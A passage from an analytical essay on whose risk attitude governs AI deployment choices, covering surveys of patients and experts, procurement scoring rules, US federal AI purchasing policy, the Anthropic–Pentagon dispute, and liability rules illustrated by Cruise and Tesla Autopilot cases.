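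Averages also hide large disagreements among patients. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, gave 802 Australians eligible for breast screening a series of choices between two screening programmes. Two specialists currently read each scan in Australia. In the experiment, AI could assist both specialists, replace one, sort the scans so that specialists read all but the very low-risk ones, or read every scan alone. The programmes also differed in accuracy, who owned the AI and how long women would wait for results.

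On average, participants would accept AI in place of one specialist if their results came 10 days sooner, AI that sorts the scans if they came 21 days sooner, and AI alone if they came 39 days sooner. The usual wait is only 14 days, so no speed-up would be enough for either of the last two. By the study's preference weights, improving the AI from beating 75% of radiologists to beating all of them would make up for less than half of the loss from replacing both specialists with AI alone.

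But this average combines groups who want quite different things. About 40% cared most about accuracy and had no clear objection even to AI reading the scans alone. Another 42% were strongly averse to AI taking over from specialists, and 18% were mostly concerned about who owned the AI and whose data had trained it. A screening service that adopted the average preference would suit none of these groups particularly well.

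The averse group could have a reason involving risk, because if one AI reads every scan, a single flaw could affect all the readings and make a bad year much worse than it would be with many separate specialists. But participants weren't told about shared flaws, and the averse group also reported more fear of AI in general.

How much risk patients accept can affect how much good a system does. Among women who had been screened before, Pearce and colleagues predicted that participation would be 22% lower if the screening service introduced AI that beats 62% of radiologists than if it waited for AI that beats them all. A health service that considers only how well the AI reads scans could detect fewer cancers overall, because fewer women would attend.

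### The same trade-off for patients and professionals

A hospital that sets the alarm threshold of a diagnostic AI has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra case detected. When Busch and colleagues asked patients about this trade-off, 47% preferred an AI that misses almost no diagnosis but often gives false alarms, 36% preferred one that almost never gives false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis, and 17% wanted the two errors to be about equally common. So no single threshold would satisfy even half of the patients. But the question gave no numbers for "often" and "sometimes", and patients may have imagined very different ones.

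Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, compared how 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals weighed the same trade-off. They asked about CT scans for bowel cancer rather than AI, but a more sensitive AI would pose the same choice. Participants chose between a standard scan and an enhanced one that detects one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened but causes more false alarms. Each false alarm leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. The researchers varied the number of false alarms between questions and worked out from the answers how many each participant would accept. They also asked about polyps, growths that can turn into cancer.

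The table gives the median answers, the alarm threshold each answer implies under the formula M/F = (1 − t)/t from the previous section, and the number of perforations the extra colonoscopies would cause.

| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false alarms accepted per extra cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Implied alarm threshold for cancer | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Perforated bowels per extra cancer found | 8.5 | 2.5 |
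| Extra false alarms accepted per extra polyp found | 22 | 6 |
| Implied alarm threshold for polyps | 4% | 14% |

Patients accepted more than three times as many false alarms as professionals in both cases. The true gap for cancer may be larger, because 4,250 was the highest number offered and 38% of patients, compared with 6% of professionals, would not choose the standard scan at any number.

A difference in risk attitude could explain the gap, but so could a difference in how bad people consider each outcome. Suppose the professionals are risk-neutral, the patients agree with them about how bad each outcome is, and everyone is thinking about their own single scan. Under Buchak's rule, the patients' answer then corresponds to a risk function of about p to the power 3.4, which is strong but not absurd risk aversion. But patients would give the same answer without any risk aversion if they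 considered a missed cancer, relative to a false alarm, 3.4 times as bad as the professionals do.

The groups also differed in age, as all of the patients were over 55 and nearly all of the professionals were younger. The professionals request, carry out or interpret these tests, so they see more of the consequences of false alarms.

Some patients may also not have thought through the consequences, since eight or nine perforated bowels is a lot of harm to accept for finding one cancer. When participants accepted even the highest number of false alarms for cancer, the researchers showed them more slides about the possible harms, and about a third then changed their minds. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences in how well people understood the choice.

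In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, Browning, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked both patients and clinicians about using AI to diagnose prostate biopsies, and found little disagreement. Among 130 members of British prostate cancer support groups, 94% were comfortable with AI if a pathologist remained responsible for the diagnosis, as were all nine clinicians who replied. Only 23% of patients would accept an AI's finding of no cancer without a pathologist checking it, even if the pathologist was confident in the AI.

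A sample of nine clinicians can reveal only a very large difference. The patients' views on who should decide are more informative. Only 26% wanted to decide whether the pathologist used AI, while 80% thought this was the pathologist's responsibility. Many patients may be content for someone else to choose, although they didn't say whose attitude to risk that person should apply.

No published study appears to have surveyed deployers, users, bystanders and regulators about the same AI deployment choice. Even separate surveys of how much AI risk deployers and regulators accept are hard to find, although these two groups make most of the decisions.

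### Does worry about AI measure risk aversion?

Surveys comparing the public with AI experts are much more common, and they usually find the public more worried. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, to rate the risks and benefits of possible developments in AI. Each person rated 15 of 71 developments, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average risk rating was 35 among the public and 19 among the experts. The average benefit rating was −5 among the public and 15 among the experts.

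These ratings show that the two groups expect different things from AI. Compared with the experts, the public also thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control. Someone who expects more harm will want more caution, even if they are risk-neutral.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how strongly each group's ratings of risk and benefit predicted its overall opinion of a development. Benefit counted 1.95 times as much as risk for the public and 3.19 times as much for the experts. This ratio is closer to a risk attitude because it reflects how much weight people give to risks after judging their size.

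These ratings don't directly measure how much risk people accept. People gave each development a single risk rating that combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so we can't tell whether they gave the worst outcomes extra weight. They also rated the risk to themselves, and a computer science professor may feel safer from job losses than a clerk does. The experts were mostly men and had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, so part of the difference may be due to age or gender rather than expertise. The experts were also academics, who know about AI but don't usually decide which system a hospital or taxi company deploys.

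Other surveys use "risk perception" to mean something even further from risk aversion. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) measures perceived AI risk with an index of four yes-or-no measures of concern, covering mental health, climate change, privacy and jobs. The index predicted how often people used generative AI better for women than for men. Among young adults, it was the second most important predictor for women and only the fifth for men. But a woman who avoids a chatbot because she thinks it harms the climate may consider that harm certain, so her choice doesn't show that she is averse to risk.

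We can therefore learn very little about risk aversion from general concern about AI. Two people can be equally worried and still disagree about whether to choose the steady system or the uneven one, and someone enthusiastic about AI may insist on the steady one.

### Do people take more or less risk for others?

Deployers and regulators mostly choose risks that other people will bear. Without surveys about AI, the best evidence on how this affects their choices comes from experiments where people make the same kind of choice for themselves and for someone else.

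In *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) combined 49 studies, with 7,576 participants, that compared the risks people take for others with those they take for themselves. They found no overall difference (0.01 standard deviations), but the results varied by type of choice. People took less risk for others in medical choices, by 0.27 standard deviations, and more in choices about relationships, such as whether to ask someone out, by 0.55. Choices about money showed no difference overall, although people took less risk for others when the choice involved losing money rather than winning it.

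Other meta-analyses broadly agree that any general difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others is small. Atanasov's earlier one combined 28 effects and found that people were slightly more cautious for others, by 0.15 standard deviations, and that the difference was larger where losses were possible. Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) found that people took slightly more risk for others on average, but again less in medicine. People show no general tendency like that of several language models in the previous section, which became clearly more cautious when they chose for a human.

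Some experiments suggest that people move closer to risk neutrality when they choose for strangers. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2017), in *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, had pairs of friends choose between sure amounts and chances of winning £100, knowing that some choices would affect real payments. On a scale where zero is risk-neutral and higher scores are more cautious, the 99 participants in the analysis averaged 0.60 for themselves, 0.55 for their friend and 0.36 for a stranger. The ten participants who were risk-seeking for themselves also moved towards neutrality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, also found that people choosing for strangers were less cautious with gains and gambled less with losses. One explanation is that people feel less fear or excitement about a risk that someone else will bear.

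If this carries over to AI, a company that chooses for thousands of strangers may be closer to risk-neutral than those strangers would be if they chose for themselves. A hospital may be more cautious than its patients would be, as people choosing for others are in medical experiments. But part of that caution could be self-protection. Batteux and colleagues cite evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they fear the legal consequences.

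How decision-makers learn about a risk may also affect how much of it they accept for others. In experiments with money, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves when they had learned the risks by experience, but not when they had read a description of them. A purchasing manager who reads a vendor's failure rates could therefore be less cautious on patients' behalf than a nurse who has watched the system fail, even if both believe the same figures.

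The choices in these studies are very different from choosing an AI system. The money experiments mostly involved very small sums, and the medical choices were hypothetical. Only 5 of the 78 effects in the 2019 meta-analysis came from people choosing for a group, as nearly every deployer does.

Deployers who try to follow other people's risk attitudes also have to guess what those attitudes are. *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking* cites research showing that people tend to believe others are less risk-averse than themselves. A deployer who makes this mistake could try to respect users' caution and still choose a system that is too risky for them.

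### How well can anyone measure a risk attitude?

A deployer could test people's risk attitudes directly, but the result depends heavily on the test. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires about how willing people are to take risks, and others were tasks such as choosing between lotteries. People's answers to different questionnaires agreed reasonably well, but their behaviour in one task barely predicted their behaviour in another or their questionnaire answers. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, the questionnaires were again more consistent than the tasks.

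Questionnaires measure risk attitude more consistently than lottery tasks do, but less precisely, because they can't separate it from beliefs about probability. Someone who describes herself as cautious may mean that she gives bad outcomes extra weight, or only that she thinks they happen often. A lottery task can separate the two by stating every probability.

Part of the disagreement may arise because people don't have one risk attitude for everything. Batteux and colleagues note that the same person's preferences differ between areas of life such as health and money. They can also differ with the probabilities involved. In the experiment with pairs of friends, participants underweighted large chances of winning and overweighted small ones. Someone who underweights a 90% chance of winning the prize overweights the 10% chance of missing it, and this leads them to choose the steady system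 over the uneven one. A test that used only small chances of winning would make the same participants look fond of risk.

A deployer who wants to know how users feel about a one-in-ten chance of a bad year should therefore ask them about that kind of chance and harm, preferably in more than one way. If the answers conflict, the deployer can't be confident that users have a settled attitude to follow.

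## Whose risk attitude does a purchasing decision follow?

When users have no settled risk attitude to follow, someone still has to choose a system, usually the deployer. A hospital's purchasing committee rarely writes down how much weight a bad year should get, but the terms of the purchase determine that weight through what the hospital measures, what it rules out and who pays when something goes wrong.

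### The case for letting the deployer decide

The deployer knows the setting. Whether a hospital could cope with 18 harms in one year depends on its staffing and on how quickly someone would notice the problem, and the hospital knows both better than a vendor, a regulator or most of its patients do.

The deployer also answers for the results. If the system fails, the hospital has to treat the injured and face their families, which gives it a reason to choose carefully. A court or a board can hold one identifiable organisation responsible for its choice, which would be much harder if everyone affected shared the decision. Patients also disagree so much about false alarms and about AI working alone that no single system could suit them all. Many seem content to leave the choice to a professional.

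These are good reasons for the deployer to make the decision, but weaker reasons for it to apply its own risk attitude. A financial adviser picks the investments because she knows the market, but she is supposed to ask how much risk her client will accept. A hospital could likewise choose the system itself but give the bad year the weight its patients would.

Accountability is the best argument for following the deployer's risk attitude. If the deployer is accountable for all of a system's harms and benefits, its own caution may be a reasonable guide. But if it is accountable for only some of them, its choice will reflect those and neglect the rest.

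### How the terms of a purchase fix a risk attitude

Suppose a buyer invites bids from the vendors of the steady system and the uneven one. The steady system causes 2 harms every year. The uneven system has a one-in-ten chance of causing 18 harms in a year and otherwise causes none. The buyer knows these figures and has to decide how to score them.

| What the buyer scores | Steady system | Uneven system | Winner |
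|---|---|---|---|
| Average harms a year | 2 | 1.8 | uneven |
| Harms in the worst possible year | 2 | 18 | steady |
| Chance of more than 5 harms in a year | 0% | 10% | steady |
| Chance of at most 1 harm in a year | 0% | 90% | uneven |

Scoring a system by its average is risk-neutral, and scoring it by its worst year is the most risk-averse rule. A buyer can also mix the two. The steady system loses on the average alone, but it wins if the worst year counts for just over 1.2% of the score and the average for the rest.

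The last two rows of the table are minimum performance requirements, which look like neutral technical standards. A ceiling of 5 harms a year rules out the uneven system. A target of at most 1 harm a year favours it, and would do so even if its bad year brought 30 harms, raising its average to 3 a year. A contract that pays the vendor a bonus for each year it meets that target therefore encourages risk-seeking, because the vendor loses the same bonus whether it misses the target by 1 harm or by 29.

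Buyers don't know the true figures and may run a pilot to estimate them. A cautious scoring rule offers little protection when the evidence comes from a short pilot. In a one-year pilot at one site, the uneven system has a 90% chance of causing no harm, and it then beats the steady system even under the worst-year rule. In the other 10% of pilots, it causes 18 harms and wins under none of the rules in the table. A buyer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad year would need 29 independent years or sites.

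An indemnity, a promise by the vendor to cover certain losses, can make the buyer's caution irrelevant. Suppose the vendor will pay for every harm after the fifth in any year, and the buyer counts only the harms it pays for itself. The uneven system still causes 18 harms in its bad year, but the buyer counts only 5. That averages 0.5 a year, against 2 for the steady system. Even with the risk function r(p) = p², the buyer treats the uneven system as equivalent to only 0.95 harms a year.

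The right to switch a system off also makes the uneven system more attractive, but only if the harms come one at a time. In a year that would have had 18 harms, a hospital that switches the system off after the third has only 3, provided that the replacement is safe. If one faulty update causes all 18 harms overnight, the hospital can't switch the system off in time to prevent them.

### Who sets the risk tolerance?

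The best-known American guide to managing AI risk leaves these choices to the organisation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guide, its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It expressly does not prescribe a level. Organisations are supposed to set and document their own, and match their precautions to it. NIST recognises that laws, industry norms and communities can influence that level.

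Risk tolerance is related to risk attitude but distinct from it. A tolerance is usually a limit on how much risk is acceptable, and someone still has to decide how to measure the risk. NIST describes risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. If an organisation multiplies the two, as many do, the uneven system scores 1.8 and the steady one 2, and the organisation has adopted risk neutrality without discussing it. An organisation that instead limits the harm in any one year has adopted a much more cautious attitude, yet both could truthfully report that they follow the framework.

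NIST does put some limits on the organisation's discretion. It advises stopping development and deployment where severe harm is already happening or a catastrophic risk is present, until someone can manage the risk. It also asks organisations to collect feedback from people outside the team and to document residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, because users and affected communities bear it. But those people only give feedback, and the organisation still decides how much risk to tolerate. This works well if the organisation shares in their losses and gains.

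### A hospital that turns down a better system

In a hospital model built by Lehner and Yeo, researchers at the non-profit MITRE Corporation, AI raises the expected utility of cancer diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40. But the hospital's own expected utility falls to 0.152 once the model includes the consequences of people discovering what the AI changed.

In their illustrative example, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Radiologists working alone miss 55 of these cancers and raise 180 false alarms. With AI, they miss 40 and raise 160. They miss 15 fewer cancers overall because they find 25 only because of the AI and miss 10 only because of it.

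To get the 0.18 and 0.40, Lehner and Yeo score a detected cancer as 2, a correct all-clear as 1, a false alarm as −1 and a missed cancer as −10. They then add a second set of utilities for cases where the AI changed the diagnosis and someone finds out. Each kind of case contributes its probability times the chance of discovery times the effect on the hospital.

| What the AI changed | Patients per 1,000 | Chance of discovery | Effect on the hospital if discovered | Contribution |
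|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a cancer | 25 | 1% | +5 | +0.001 |
| Missed a cancer | 10 | 80% | −30 | −0.240 |
| Caused a false alarm | 70 | 10% | −2 | −0.014 |
| Avoided a false alarm | 90 | 1% | +5 | +0.005 |

The total is −0.248, which reduces 0.400 to 0.152. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the 10 missed cancers, because a review may conclude that the radiologist gave in to the AI. The hospital gets almost no credit for the 25 extra cancers found.

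This gap comes from different stakes, not different risk attitudes. Even if the hospital and the patient were both risk-neutral, the hospital would turn the system down and the patient would want it. The hospital's lawyers might describe the refusal as prudence, but the hospital's incentives would explain it.

The result depends on numbers that Lehner and Yeo acknowledge are invented, and it isn't very robust. If the penalty for a discovered miss were 26 instead of 30, or if reviews traced 70% of misses instead of 80%, the hospital would do better with the AI. The utilities behind the 0.18 and 0.40 are also a poor measure of the benefit to patients. Lehner and Yeo chose them from the hospital's point of view, and the −10 for a missed cancer partly reflects malpractice costs. But patients benefit from the AI on any sensible scoring, because it makes both missed cancers and false alarms less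 common.

The model is most useful for showing how a deployer's stakes can change the way it uses a system, as well as whether it buys one. In one simulation, radiologists accept the AI's verdict whenever the AI is confident. When the AI and the radiologists tend to make different mistakes, this gives patients a benefit of 0.078 over unaided diagnosis but leaves the hospital worse off. In another, radiologists accept only the AI's confident findings of cancer and check every possible all-clear themselves. The benefit to patients falls about 15%, to 0.066, but the hospital gains too. The hospital prefers this second arrangement because it prevents the errors that lead to blame, though an outsider would probably call it the cautious one.

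Buyers can reduce the distortion by changing which errors come to light. Lehner and Yeo consider replacing an algorithm that advises parole boards with a more accurate one. If the new algorithm recommends parole for someone who then commits a serious crime, reporters can check whether the old one would have refused. If the new one keeps someone in prison whom the old one would have released, nobody can discover whether that prevented a crime. Every news story will therefore count against the new algorithm. If the boards receive advice from both, the old algorithm's mistakes become visible as well. A hospital could likewise expose its old system's mistakes by running the new one alongside it during a pilot.

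Lehner and Yeo's work also weakens the claim that the deployer knows best. A hospital would naturally ask its own clinicians how often AI might mislead them, but Lehner and Yeo expect clinicians to overestimate this, because experts tend to be overconfident in their unaided judgement and to believe in hindsight that they would have caught an error.

### Why California suspended Cruise

Lehner and Yeo's real-world example of this problem is the robotaxi company Cruise, which lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. In their account, the public reaction to one freak accident outweighed a much better average safety record. They leave out Cruise's dealings with its regulators, which make the case a less clear example.

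California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits three weeks after the accident, saying that the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department's order, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video and probably had connection problems, but hadn't told the officials about the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false accident report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

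A risk-neutral regulator who didn't care about headlines could have suspended Cruise on these facts. Regulators depend on companies for much of their safety evidence, and a company that leaves out the worst part of an accident gives them reason to doubt its other figures. Cruise had published a finding that its cars caused 94% fewer accidents than human ride-hail drivers. The comparison covered about a million driverless miles, while Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each road death. So even if the figure was right, it was very weak evidence of how often the cars would cause the worst accidents.

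Public reaction may still have influenced the decision, as Lehner and Yeo believe, but distrust of Cruise's evidence could also explain it. GM's later decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis is even weaker evidence for their account, since GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding the business.

### What US agencies must do when they buy AI

Federal agencies are among the few deployers whose purchasing rules are public. Two White House memoranda from April 2025 apply to most of them, though not to AI in national security systems. M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI. M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it. (OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the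 agencies' spending.)

The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Since April 2026, an agency must stop using such a system if it doesn't meet minimum practices. The agency has to test the system before deployment and assess its impact. Someone inside the agency who didn't work on the system must review that assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to appeal to a human, and the public must have a way to give feedback.

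This closely follows the case for letting the deployer decide. An identifiable person inside the agency is accountable for the risk, ideally at the lowest appropriate level. But neither memorandum specifies how much weight that person should give to bad outcomes, so an official who approves the uneven system and one who insists on the steady system could both comply. The closest thing to a rule about worst cases is a requirement that high-impact AI have a fail-safe to minimise the risk of significant harm, and this applies only "when practicable".

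An agency's chief AI officer may also waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must reconfirm each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must generally publish a summary with its reasons. A waiver that reduces overall risk can directly serve the public's interests, but one that protects critical operations lets the agency, through its own officer, weigh its needs against other people's safety.

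Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. These limits keep the possible harm small, but they also make a pilot more likely to miss a bad year.

OMB's purchasing memorandum is more specific about evidence. Agencies must run their independent tests on data they choose themselves, under conditions as close as possible to real use, and should keep that data from the vendor. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to return to an earlier version if an update falls below the agreed performance, and to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system. It also recommends incentive payments but warns agencies to check that the measures match the results they want, a check that the bonus for at most 1 harm a year would fail.

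A newer contract clause gives agencies more power to react after something goes wrong. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, put it into effect on 19 October 2026 for contracts to buy large language models and products built around them. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, writes that the government may suspend use of a model at any time, whereas a June draft tied suspension to performance problems. The vendor must also report, within seven days, any significant change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes it less truthful.

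These terms protect agencies better against harms that build up than against sudden ones. An agency might use a weakened model for a week before hearing about the change, and a right to suspend helps only once someone has noticed a problem. If the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failure, the clause also caps the vendor's liability for the cost of decommissioning the system at 25% of the value of the affected order, and the agency bears the rest.

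One requirement comes close to specifying a risk attitude for the model. Vendors must make reasonable efforts to build models that acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This requirement discourages guessing, but it sets no penalty for wrong answers and no confidence threshold, so models that guess at very different rates could satisfy it.

GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and plans a formal rulemaking with public comment. For now, the clause overrides any conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). An earlier draft, from March 2026, would have gone further by giving the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", as the law firm Baker Botts pointed out. The June draft pulled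 back from this, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### When the supplier refuses

The US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already disagreed over "any lawful purpose." Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. When the two later negotiated over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

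After the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, restricting the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon. The department relied on two legal grounds, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled one designation illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

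According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argued in the appeal that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority. The court's majority found the Pentagon had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

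The courts were deciding whether the department had acted lawfully, which doesn't settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. The democratic argument for the department is that Congress and the courts set the limits on military force and surveillance, so a company that adds its own is making public policy without a vote. But a lawful use can still be a bad idea for a particular model, and the developer may know better than the buyer how that model fails. The people whom a weapon might kill by mistake, or whom the government might watch, also have no part in the contract. A supplier's refusal may be the only point in the purchase at which anyone gives their interests extra weight.

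Anthropic and the department could each be very cautious about a different bad outcome, so it would be too simple to call one risk-averse and the other risk-tolerant. A supplier may worry most about a weapon that kills the wrong people, while a military buyer may worry most about a model that refuses a lawful task during an operation. Some of the disagreement has little to do with risk, since someone who considers mass surveillance wrong would object to it even if the system never made a mistake.

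Ordinarily, a buyer and supplier who can't agree on acceptable risk don't sign a contract, and the buyer looks for another supplier. If every capable supplier set the same limits, purchases would follow the suppliers' risk attitude, even though no deployer chose it. If the government can penalize a supplier for setting limits, beyond denying it the contract, other suppliers have a reason to drop their own limits, whatever they think of the risk.

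## What risk attitude do liability and insurance build in?

A purchase contract binds only the buyer and the supplier, so a pedestrian whom an AI system injures depends mainly on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Liability also gives a deployer a reason to prevent harms it expects to pay for. How much weight the deployer gives to a rare bad year depends on which rule the courts apply and on who ends up paying.

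### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A precaution is due if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

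B < P × L

The right-hand side is an expected value, so the formula is risk-neutral. The uneven system has a one-in-ten chance of an 18-harm year. If each harm costs $1 million, a monitor that prevents the bad years saves $1.8 million a year on average. The deployer has to buy the monitor if it costs $1.5 million a year, but at $2.5 million can leave it out and owe nothing to the 18 people hurt in a bad year. A cautious chooser with the risk function r(p) = p² would pay up to $3.42 million a year for the monitor.

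Taken literally, the formula can even count against a cautious deployer. The steady system causes 2 harms every year, and switching to an uneven system would prevent an average of 0.2 harms a year at no extra cost. Someone hurt by the steady system could argue that the deployer was negligent to keep it.

Courts are rarely that literal. American judges mostly tell juries to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and a juror may well think that a careful person gives the bad year extra weight. Jurors also hear the case after the accident, when it's hard to judge how unlikely it seemed beforehand. In the example, the $2.5 million monitor becomes a required precaution if jurors put the chance of a bad year above about 14%. A verdict can therefore look risk-averse when the jurors have only overestimated the probability.

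### Paying for every harm

Strict liability makes the injurer pay even if it took reasonable care. A deployer that is strictly liable for everything expects to pay for 1.8 harms a year with the uneven system and 2 with the steady one, so it chooses the uneven system if it is risk-neutral. It also buys the monitor in the same cases as under the Hand formula, since it would spend $1.5 million to avoid $1.8 million in payments but would not spend $2.5 million. But the deployer pays for the harm that remains, which under negligence the victims of a careful deployer would bear themselves.

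In its basic form, strict liability sets a risk-neutral price on harm, since a deployer pays 18 times as much for 18 harms as for one. But the deployer applies its own risk attitude to that price. A small clinic that one bad year could ruin may refuse the uneven system, while a company with thousands of independent sites has little reason to refuse it.

This flexibility is a large part of the case for liability. Whoever profits from the system pays for its failures, and nobody has to decide in advance how much weight to give a bad year. If compensation were complete, victims wouldn't need the deployer to share their risk attitude, because an accident would leave them no worse off.

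But compensation for serious injuries is never complete, and for death it hardly makes sense. US courts usually base damages for a death on what the family lost rather than on what life was worth to the person who died. So the people most exposed to the bad year still carry much of the risk, and the deployer pays too little even by a risk-neutral standard.

### Two tests for a defective design

American courts hold makers strictly liable for defective products, so a maker's liability depends on what counts as a defect. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) set out two tests for defective design in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system.

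Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that without it the product wasn't reasonably safe. Courts usually compare the costs and benefits of the alternative, much as in the Hand formula. Someone hurt in the uneven system's bad year couldn't easily win by offering the steady system as the alternative, because the steady system causes more harm on average.

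Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or foreseeable way. Users may know and accept that a system causes 2 scattered harms a year, and still be shocked by a year with 18. The uneven system could then be defective even though it causes fewer harms on average.

The consumer test isn't consistently risk-averse, because a dangerous product can pass if everyone knows about the danger, and a fairly safe one can fail if its maker promised too much. The test takes the user's view into account, but that view mixes beliefs about how the product works with attitudes to risk, and marketing can change both.

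In Florida, a claimant needs to satisfy only the consumer test. The court considered what "a reasonable consumer in McGee's shoes" would have expected. George McGee was the driver, and the people Autopilot had allegedly harmed were standing beside a parked car. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first case of its kind with a third-party victim, yet its outcome could depend on how much safety drivers expect, which may differ from what pedestrians would accept.

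### Did the Autopilot jury overreact?

In April 2019 McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

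Tesla blamed McGee alone and argued that carmakers don't insure the world against reckless drivers. It also argued that no other car would have stopped in time, since its automatic brakes were designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane. The judge replied that Florida claimants don't have to produce a better design.

The evidence for Tesla's liability fits the Hand formula quite well, because some of the missing precautions looked cheap. The case is therefore not clear evidence that jurors react to one terrible accident and ignore a system's average record. Tesla had described Autopilot's steering feature as intended only for highways and limited-access roads, and the car could already detect what kind of road it was on. Cadillac's competing system already worked only on suitable roads. An expert for the claimants also criticised how easily drivers could ignore Autopilot's warnings. After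 three warnings, Autopilot switched off for the rest of the drive, but McGee could restart it by parking briefly, and on average he did so within 2.5 minutes. Tesla later introduced a one-week suspension.

The punitive damages, about 4.7 times the compensation, are harder to reconcile with risk neutrality. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) explains that business groups want the court to reject the punitive award as excessive and to decline to require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The page listed the appeal as pending in summer 2026.

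Even a small chance of punitive damages can change a deployer's choice. Suppose juries add them after an 18-harm year but not after a year with 2 scattered harms. If punitive damages raise the expected cost of each harm in the 18-harm year by just over 11%, the uneven system costs more than the steady one. Punitive damages can then have the same effect as risk aversion, at a level no legislature or regulator chose.

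Economists usually defend punitive damages as a way to correct for harms that are never traced to whoever caused them. If victims trace only half of a product's harms to its maker, doubling the damages makes the maker pay for all the harm on average. This argument supports extra damages for scattered harms that are easy to miss, but gives little reason for them after a disaster that everyone notices.

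### Few cases reach a jury

Most injury claims about driver assistance end without a verdict. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case about a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph, killing the driver. The judge had already ruled that the name "Autopilot" was plausibly misleading. Lambert (2026) writes in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that Tesla usually settles fatal cases just before trial and lost badly the one time it didn't. In fact, a California jury cleared Tesla in 2023 over another fatal crash.

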